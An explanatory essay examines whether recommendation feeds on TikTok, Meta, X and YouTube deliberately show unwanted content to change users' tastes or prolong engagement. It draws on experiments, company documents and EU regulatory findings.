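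In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of recommendations on real people. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran three experiments with 7,851 participants, using real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Each person began with one video and then chose from four recommendations at a time, watching up to five videos. They randomly assigned people to recommendations that mostly took the same side as the last video or to an even mix of both sides. They surveyed everyone a week before the session and again after it.

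The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their political attitudes. This is evidence against any theory that a handful of videos can quickly transform a typical viewer.

The study is a less direct test of preference shaping. The surveys measured opinions and trust in the media, not taste in videos, and someone could start to enjoy videos about guns without changing their mind about gun control. Only the enjoyment would matter to a platform that maximises engagement. The slanted recommendations also offered people more of the side they had just watched, whereas the tampering strategy depends on showing them the other side. Nobody had trained the site's recommender to find the videos that would change people most.

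The usual objection to such results is that short experiments may miss slow change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small groups of susceptible people. A simple comparison between two halves of their sample could reliably detect a shift of about 0.06 standard deviations, but would miss a shift of 0.01 per session. A hundred such sessions would add up to a full standard deviation if nothing faded, but if half of the accumulated shift faded before each new session, the total would never exceed 0.02 standard deviations. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how long each small change lasts, which can't be measured in a single session.

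Longer studies have so far added little support for the idea that feeds change what people like. Liu and colleagues cite a longitudinal experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges got people to watch more balanced news without a detectable effect on their attitudes. An analysis of over 50,000 Amazon customers, published by HackerNoon, found a significant rise over time in *Barrier-to-Exit*, a measure meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. However, the calculation produced a biased sample, so the result may not apply to Amazon's customers in general. The rise could also mean that the system was slow to detect new tastes, not that it had influenced old ones.

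### Does TikTok steer accounts towards extremes?

To change people's tastes, a feed might gradually change what it shows them. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, looked for such changes using 68 bot accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Different bots supported opposing sides of four contested topics: the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccination, climate change and American politics. Cooking served as a neutral comparison.

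The bots spent a day searching for videos that matched their assigned interests, then 9 or 15 days on the For You page. A language model used each video's description and audio transcript to judge whether it matched the bot's topic and stance. If it did, the bot watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the bot skipped it.

TikTok personalised the feeds much more for cooking than for the contested topics other than American politics. For climate change and vaccination, it tended to steer the accounts away from contested videos and towards neutral ones. But it reinforced the accounts' interest in American politics, and those feeds drifted towards left-leaning videos. Pecher and colleagues think this drift may reflect events in the country at the time. Overall, accounts on the contested topics also tended to get more videos that agreed with their assigned stance.

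This is poor evidence for a general push towards extremes, since several topics moved the other way. It also can't show whether TikTok changes what people like, because bots have no preferences to change. But using bots does rule out changes in the viewer's tastes as a cause of drift in these feeds. With a human viewer, the feed and the person's tastes could each influence the other.

The bots used TikTok's website, where an earlier audit found that most likes never reached the company's records. If that was still happening, the feeds may have responded mainly to how long the bots watched.

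### Do real feeds plan ahead?

Large platforms have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendation. Carroll and colleagues point to projects at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere that brought significant improvements in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook had begun to build such systems into its platform. But judging by their titles, the two company papers they cite cover a general software platform and a way to control how often the company delivers a product, neither of which implies a system that plans a sequence of posts. In the exchange with Shah, the post's author estimated that recommenders built with reinforcement learning were "a small, but increasing fraction" of the total.

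Zou and colleagues designed an objective for product feeds that rewards long-term engagement. One of its rewards is a constant divided by the time until the user's next visit, so a return after six hours gives the system four times the reward of a return after a day. An objective like this could favour changing what people like if that brought them back sooner. The researchers tested their system on synthetic data and real shopping records, and trained it partly with a simulator because learning from scratch on live customers would have annoyed them.

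The scoring that X and TikTok have described looks more like the single-step kind. Either company could still plan further ahead elsewhere in its system, or use A/B tests that measure return visits to choose which changes to keep.

Some companies optimise for long-term engagement, but their feeds are not known to change people's tastes on purpose. To judge whether a particular feed has an incentive to do so, outsiders would need to know what the system is rewarded for, how many steps ahead it counts rewards and how heavily it discounts later ones. Companies rarely publish all three. Even a system with that incentive may not be able to change people's tastes.

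### Learning a taste or creating one

The opening example could also describe exploration. Perhaps the user always had the tastes that yield eight minutes per video, and the system needed three poorly chosen videos to discover them. The activity record would show three short views and then many long ones whether the system changed the user's tastes or discovered them. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the researchers favoured the explanation that the system had learned about existing tastes.

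A created taste isn't always bad. People come to love jazz or chess through repeated exposure, and Krueger and colleagues don't want recommenders to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. The popular suspicion depends on whether the platform showed people unwelcome videos in order to make those people easier to engage.

Platforms could distinguish between learning a user's existing tastes and creating new ones by occasionally inserting videos on a random topic. The table gives two invented cases in which gardening comes to fill a similar share of the feed.

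| | Gardening's share of the feed, week 1 to week 8 | Like rate for random gardening videos, week 1 to week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns a taste | 2% to 20% | 40% to 40% |
| The user's taste changes | 2% to 20% | 10% to 40% |

The random choice matters because a system that gets better at picking gardening videos will collect more likes even if people's tastes stay the same. Some people take up gardening every spring anyway, so researchers would also need a comparison group whose feed contained hardly any gardening apart from the random videos. If the like rate rose only in the group with more gardening in its feed, exposure would be changing tastes.

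A third group could get the same number of gardening videos, but only ones the system predicted they would enjoy. If tastes changed just as much in that group, the unwelcome videos would not have contributed to the change, and a platform that wanted to shape its users would do better to leave them out.

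## What "deliberately" could mean, and what company records show

"Deliberately" could mean that staff decided to show people videos they dislike, that staff knew this was happening and failed to act, or that the pattern emerged in training without anyone choosing it. A study could prove that unwanted videos lengthen sessions, or shift people's tastes in a profitable direction, without showing that anyone at the platform chose the videos for that reason.

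### Four senses of the word

| Sense | What would have to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff add unwanted items in order to hold attention | Convince staff that the items don't hold attention. Do they take them out? |
| Tolerance | Staff know that the system shows unwanted items because they hold attention, and leave it alone | Give staff a way to remove the items without losing engagement. Do they use it? |
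| Selection | Training or A/B tests favour the pattern because it raises engagement, though nobody chose it | Repeat the training or tests where the items don't raise engagement. Does the pattern disappear? |
| Planning | The system itself represents the later effect of an unwanted item, and chooses the item for that effect | Change the system's estimate of the later effect and nothing else. Does it choose differently? |

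All four tests depend on whether the items would remain if they did nothing for engagement, but they apply this question to different things. Design depends on what staff believe. A company that added disliked items to its feed because of a mistaken theory about slot machines would be doing so deliberately, even if those items drove people away. Selection requires that the items raised engagement, or appeared to in noisy data, regardless of what staff believed.

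Tolerance is the hardest to judge because it lies between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. A bar owner may know that cheap drinks lead to fights but not want the fights. Most people would judge the owner more harshly for keeping the doorman at home because fights drew a paying crowd. Staff who leave unwanted posts in a feed could be in either position. They may see the posts as an unavoidable result of imperfect predictions, or they may have a fix and withhold it because the posts are profitable.

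The tests also need to account for amounts. Suppose a platform uses 10 slots in every 100 to try out new videos, and would use only 7 if variety had no effect on how long people stayed. Seven of the trial videos would then remain even if they did nothing to keep people scrolling, but the other three would not. A company could truthfully say that it runs trials to learn, and a critic could still be right that it runs more of them than learning requires.

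Exploration is a further problem for a test based only on engagement. It would fail the test because it raises engagement by helping the system choose better videos later, although it has nothing to do with the appeal of bad videos. A second test is whether the platform would replace the unwanted video with one the user liked, if the liked video served the same purpose. A trial video provides information, and a football video between two recipes provides a break from cooking, so the platform would make the swap in both cases. It would have a reason to refuse only if the user's dislike itself raised engagement, as it would under contrast or tenderising.

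### Can a ranking system intend anything?

Design and tolerance are about people, and selection requires no intention. Only planning requires the software itself to have an intention, and whether it can have one depends on what an intention is.

One definition of "deliberately" depends only on what a system would do in different circumstances. A system acts in order to bring about an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been certain anyway. For example, suppose a system shows a dull video in slot 6 and the user stays until slot 20. If the system would have shown something better had the user been certain to stay until slot 20 anyway, then it showed the dull video to keep the user there. This definition doesn't depend on consciousness, and engineers could test by experiment whether a system meets it.

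The usual objection to saying that a ranking system acts deliberately is that intention requires beliefs. A person who shows you a dull video to keep you watching must believe it will work, and a ranking system arguably doesn't believe anything.

The strength of this argument depends on the system. X's published scoring formula uses estimates of how likely a user is to like, reply to or reject each post. Even if those estimates count as beliefs, none of them is about how one post will change the user's response to the next, so this part of X's system can't intend that effect.

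A long-horizon system is a harder case because it may give each option a single number that estimates all the engagement that will follow. If dull videos did prolong sessions, a dull video could get a high number. A sceptic can reply that this is still far short of a belief that dull videos hold people's attention, because the system can use the number only to rank options, while someone with that belief could also use it to explain the choice or hide it from an auditor. A system that simulated users would come closer, since it would make separate predictions about how a person's tastes or mood would change. Carroll and colleagues' forecasting model does something like this for tastes, although they built it to detect unwanted shifts.

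The dispute matters less than it seems to for preventing the behaviour. An internal estimate that responds to evidence and guides choices will produce the same feed whether or not it counts as a belief. The dispute matters more for assigning blame, where it could mislead people. Saying that "the algorithm" did something deliberately may suggest that the company didn't, even though staff chose what the system is rewarded for.

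Manipulation usually means intended influence that is hidden or gets around a person's own judgement. A platform that secretly added videos because they irritated people would fit the word much better than one that announced it was adding unfamiliar videos, since the second would be open about the general practice even if it didn't label each video.

### How a small website ended up with clickbait

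The discussion forum LessWrong provides an example of the difference between tolerating content people dislike and selecting it. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* is a developer's unusually frank account of adding recommendations to the forum's front page. The team used an outside company's recommender and didn't know which algorithms it ran. In the first tests, people who saw the recommendations clicked 20% to 30% more often than a comparison group. The developer later found that the extra clicks came from the posts with the most provocative titles.

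Until then, the clickbait was there only through selection, because nobody had asked for it or knew about it. If the developer had left it in place after seeing it, that would have been tolerance.

The team instead rotated the recommendations so that the same few posts didn't stay at the top. It also required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old and another 30% to be between a month and a year old. These rules, particularly the ones about age, reduced clicks, but the developer kept them. Recommendations filled half of the new default list, so about a quarter of what readers saw was more than a year old. LessWrong deliberately mixed in posts it expected people to click on less, because the team thought those posts were better.

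Readers still saw some posts they didn't want, for more ordinary reasons. One complained of being shown posts he had already read or had decided not to read. The team replied that it had mostly managed to filter out posts people had read, but that posts they had seen and chosen not to click were harder to avoid. But it had also found that readers clicked about 10% of the time on posts they had previously opened but not finished, compared with about 4% for other posts, so it expected to try bringing back some of the unfinished ones.

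That plan could help, since people may want to finish what they started. But it also shows how a click rate can outweigh a complaint even when nobody wants to annoy readers. Larger companies have much more money at stake, and one developer looking through a list of posts is a poor model for how they make decisions.

### TikTok's reasons for showing irrelevant videos

In June 2020, TikTok published its first explanation of how the For You feed works (Tubefilter, 2020). TikTok wrote that users may sometimes see a video that doesn't match their interests and doesn't have many likes, and called this "an important and intentional component of our approach to recommendation". The passage was still in a version dated November 2023.

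TikTok has said publicly that it shows people off-interest videos on purpose, and gave two reasons. The videos let users discover new topics, creators and points of view, and their reactions help TikTok identify what is popular with "a wider range of audiences", which improves other people's feeds. These are the two kinds of exploration described earlier.

In December 2021, TikTok (2021) added a well-being reason. It wrote that too much of anything could be a problem, and that some videos can reinforce a painful experience, as when someone sees a video about a break-up just after going through one.

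These public company statements explain the practice entirely by its benefits to users. An internal TikTok document that Ben Smith of *The New York Times* obtained in 2021 gave a more commercial reason. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, it came from an employee disturbed that TikTok was distributing content that could encourage self-harm, and the company confirmed that it was authentic. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* lists the algorithm's four goals as "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". A flowchart in the document traced the number of people who use the app each day mainly to the time they spend on it and whether they come back.

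In the most relevant passage, TikTok's staff wrote that if the app keeps pushing one kind of video to a user who likes it, "he would quickly get bored and close the app". To prevent this, the app might make a "forced recommendation" of something new, according to *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021), an article on a site that mirrors The Verge.

This TikTok record comes closer to the popular suspicion than any other company record described here. Staff considered overriding what the user seemed to want at that moment, and the stated reason was to stop the user from leaving. If they had learned that new topics didn't prevent boredom, they would have had less reason to force them, though they might still have wanted some for trials or to give new creators an audience. Mixing in *different* videos to hold attention therefore seems to have been deliberate, at least as a method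 TikTok described to its employees.

But the passage is about satiation, which a video the user likes would relieve just as well, so TikTok would accept the swap. Staff must have known that users wouldn't like many of the forced recommendations. They had reason to accept this for the sake of variety, but nothing in the quoted passages suggests they thought the failed recommendations themselves kept people watching.

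Gizmodo Australia reproduces the document's formula for scoring a video:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P stands for a predicted probability and E for an expected amount. Press accounts don't define V, but it is presumably the value TikTok placed on each reaction. The formula contains no bonus for videos the user will dislike. It also has no penalty for predicted rejection, although staff called it "highly simplified", and TikTok's current list of predictions includes the chance that a user will tap "Not interested". A forced recommendation would probably need a separate step, because this formula would keep choosing cooking videos as long as TikTok predicted that the user would watch them.

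Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document, called the system it described "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff", as quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). He attributed TikTok's advantage to huge amounts of data and a receptive audience. He also noted that the document gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions, so the lack of any mention of a more devious technique is only weak evidence that none existed. The document also predates the change in TikTok's American ownership.

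TikTok has since described another reason to break up a run of similar videos. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment for the European Union, which describes "dispersion models". These avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that TikTok's rules permit but that may become harmful with repetition. If the models work as described, a person who has been watching sad videos might be shown something else, even if the system predicted that another sad video would keep them watching longer.

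Outsiders can't check this. Isola points out that TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". TikTok also gives little information about how often similar recommendations follow one another or whether such sequences keep people on the app. It cites its removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that the remaining risk is moderate. But dispersion is for videos that don't break the rules, so the removals don't show whether dispersion works.

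A feed could therefore show an unexpected woodworking video to test a new upload, to find out whether the user likes woodworking, to prevent boredom or to interrupt a run of sad videos, and it would look the same to the user in every case.

### What Meta knew, and what it did

Meta's records are more useful for judging tolerance. In 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by recommender-system experts, quotes the passage and notes that internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen showed the same pattern.

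To tolerate the problem, staff must know about it and leave it alone. Zuckerberg's note shows that he knew about one type of unwanted post, those that people engage with but later say they dislike. It doesn't show that Meta left the problem alone, because he also proposed giving such posts less distribution. Moehring and colleagues dispute that the pattern is "natural", as he called it. They argue that ranking systems help create it, partly by encouraging people to make the kind of posts the systems reward.

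Meta has also described ways of giving more weight to what people say they want. Since 2019, Facebook has asked some users whether a post was worth their time, and used the answers to move similar posts up or down. In a 2021 company statement, *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta announced further surveys that would ask whether people wanted more or less of topics such as cooking, sport and politics, and what they thought of posts that drew a lot of angry reactions. Facebook would also make the button for hiding a post easier to find. Gupta acknowledged that people were complaining about too much politics and about other posts that spoiled their feeds.

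A company that wanted disliked posts in the feed would have little reason to build this. But the statement gives no weights, and engagement was to remain "one of many types of signals". Gupta's description would fit a system in which the surveys decided which posts came first, or one that used them only to break ties. To judge tolerance, we would need to know how much engagement the company gave up. For example, we would need to know whether Meta kept changes that reduced the number of posts people said weren't worth their time but also cut the time they spent on Facebook by 1%. The closest evidence is the company's decision not to adopt an unranked feed, though it may have had business reasons for that.

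Moehring and colleagues recommend two disclosures that would help. Platforms would publish the weights in their ranking formulas and the measures they use to judge the teams that design those formulas. They would also run *holdout experiments*, which exempt some users from all feed changes for at least a year, and publish the overall results. If people with the newer feed used the platform more but valued it less, and the company kept the changes, outsiders would have good evidence of tolerance.

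### What X's weights reward

The August 2026 weights that X published, described earlier, heavily penalise predicted rejection. If X's staff had designed the feed to include posts that people reject, the code might instead contain a bonus for it. The weights are stronger evidence than a company statement, although X held back some parts of the system.

The penalties apply only to rejection that takes the form of a tap on a control. A post that a user would scroll past in boredom simply earns few points, so it can still appear when nothing better is available. And an angry reply still earns points. Take two invented posts. One has a 10% chance of a like and nothing else. The other has a 4% chance of an angry reply. Using the August weights:

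pleasant post = 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05

annoying post = 0.04 × 5 = 0.20

The penalty would cancel this advantage if the annoying post had at least a 0.35% chance of being marked "not interested" (0.15 / 43). Most of the Kuaishou users described earlier rejected or reported videos less often than that, at fewer than one in a thousand. With a 0.1% chance of rejection, the annoying post would still score about 0.16, three times as much as the pleasant one.

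X's staff chose to give replies a high weight, perhaps to encourage conversation. If the weight also promotes posts that people object to, that effect could have begun as unintended selection. Researchers have now publicly suggested that the weight may have this effect, so the company must know it is possible. Leaving the weights alone would start to look like tolerance, unless the changes to reply handling that X's former head of product has mentioned already fix the problem.

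### The European Commission's cases

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces the act against those platforms, announced three sets of findings in 2026 that are relevant to how feeds hold attention. All three are preliminary, meaning the Commission has set out its case and the company can inspect the file and reply before any decision.

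The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission argues that by constantly "rewarding" people with new content, TikTok fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". It also accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A TikTok spokesperson called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

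The press release describes new videos as rewards, which recalls the slot-machine comparison, but it doesn't mention unwanted videos. If anything, its complaint about personalisation suggests that TikTok is too good at finding videos people will watch.

The European Commission made much the same case against Meta on 10 July in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Meta's spokesman Ben Walters disagreed, saying the findings didn't properly account for the significant steps the company had taken to protect teenagers, according to Radio Svoboda's *Єврокомісія попередньо встановила, що соцмережі Meta «викликають звикання» й порушують закони ЄС*. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis for the Commission's position as "contestable".

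This case isn't about interleaving either, but one proposed remedy could produce useful evidence. The Commission wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". If Meta did so for some users before others, researchers could see which posts the change removed from feeds, which would come close to the table's test for selection. Posts that people reject would become rarer if the pursuit of engagement had been keeping them there. If they stayed about as common, prediction errors or variety rules would be a better explanation.

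The 6 November finding against TikTok concerns the feed's content more directly, and it is nearly the opposite of the popular suspicion. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the problem as a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who watch videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that each swipe or like brings more of the same, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

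The Commission accuses TikTok of mixing in too few different videos, saying the company's efforts to diversify recommendations don't do enough to reduce repetition.

Another part of the November finding does concern unwanted items. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks the "Not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests. If that is right and TikTok's staff know it, they are tolerating a system that responds to people's viewing time by showing them videos they have asked not to see.

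The bot experiments by Kaplan and colleagues partly conflict with this, because the button worked well even for accounts that had watched the videos before rejecting them. But the relapses in the same study suggest that viewing time can sometimes outweigh the button. The Commission says it wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal.

Those remedies might protect people from harmful sequences but make their feeds less enjoyable. A system that couldn't use viewing time would learn less from skips, and a more varied feed would contain more topics that the user hasn't shown an interest in. If the Commission requires these changes, a typical feed could look more like a deliberate mixture of liked and unwanted videos than it does now.

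The findings against TikTok were still preliminary in mid-November, when *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) argued for binding rules on the design of such feeds. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker says TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. The Commission is also still investigating whether Facebook and Instagram create rabbit holes.

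Even a final decision against either company might not establish whether anything was deliberate. The act requires platforms to assess their risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, so a company could breach it through carelessness or comply while still showing people a dull video in every third slot. The evidence may be more informative than the verdict. The Commission has examined internal data and documents from both companies, and a full decision might reveal what their staff knew about particular features, depending on how much of that material the Commission publishes.

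### What to look for in American lawsuits

US state attorneys general, families and school districts have sued platforms. Moehring and colleagues describe claims that algorithms cause a range of harms. Courts have had to decide how those claims fit with the constitutional protection of free speech and with Section 230, a law that shields websites from much of the liability for what their users post. Holt (2026) reports in *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* that Google, Meta and TikTok have sued California over its law on addictive features.

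A complaint is a set of allegations, and the plaintiffs choose which internal messages to quote. When plaintiffs compare a feed to a slot machine, they usually mean that its rewards are unpredictable, which doesn't require showing people videos they dislike. Claims about infinite scroll or notifications are even less relevant to whether feeds deliberately include disliked videos, because those features would work the same way if every video were good.

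A verdict is stronger evidence than a complaint, but only on the question the court had to decide. In a negligence case, jurors decide whether a company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused harm. They can find against the company without deciding why a particular video was in anyone's feed. A case that requires proof of deception depends on what the company told people, which could be false even if its feed contained no unwanted videos.

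The internal records that companies have to hand over in such cases could reveal much more. An email in which an employee calls the app addictive or mentions variable rewards would show how that employee thought about the app, but not how the feed chooses videos. A report of an A/B test would be stronger evidence if the test added videos that the system predicted people would dislike, and the company launched the change because sessions got longer. It would be stronger still if the team had also tried liked or neutral videos in the same slots and rejected them because people scrolled less.
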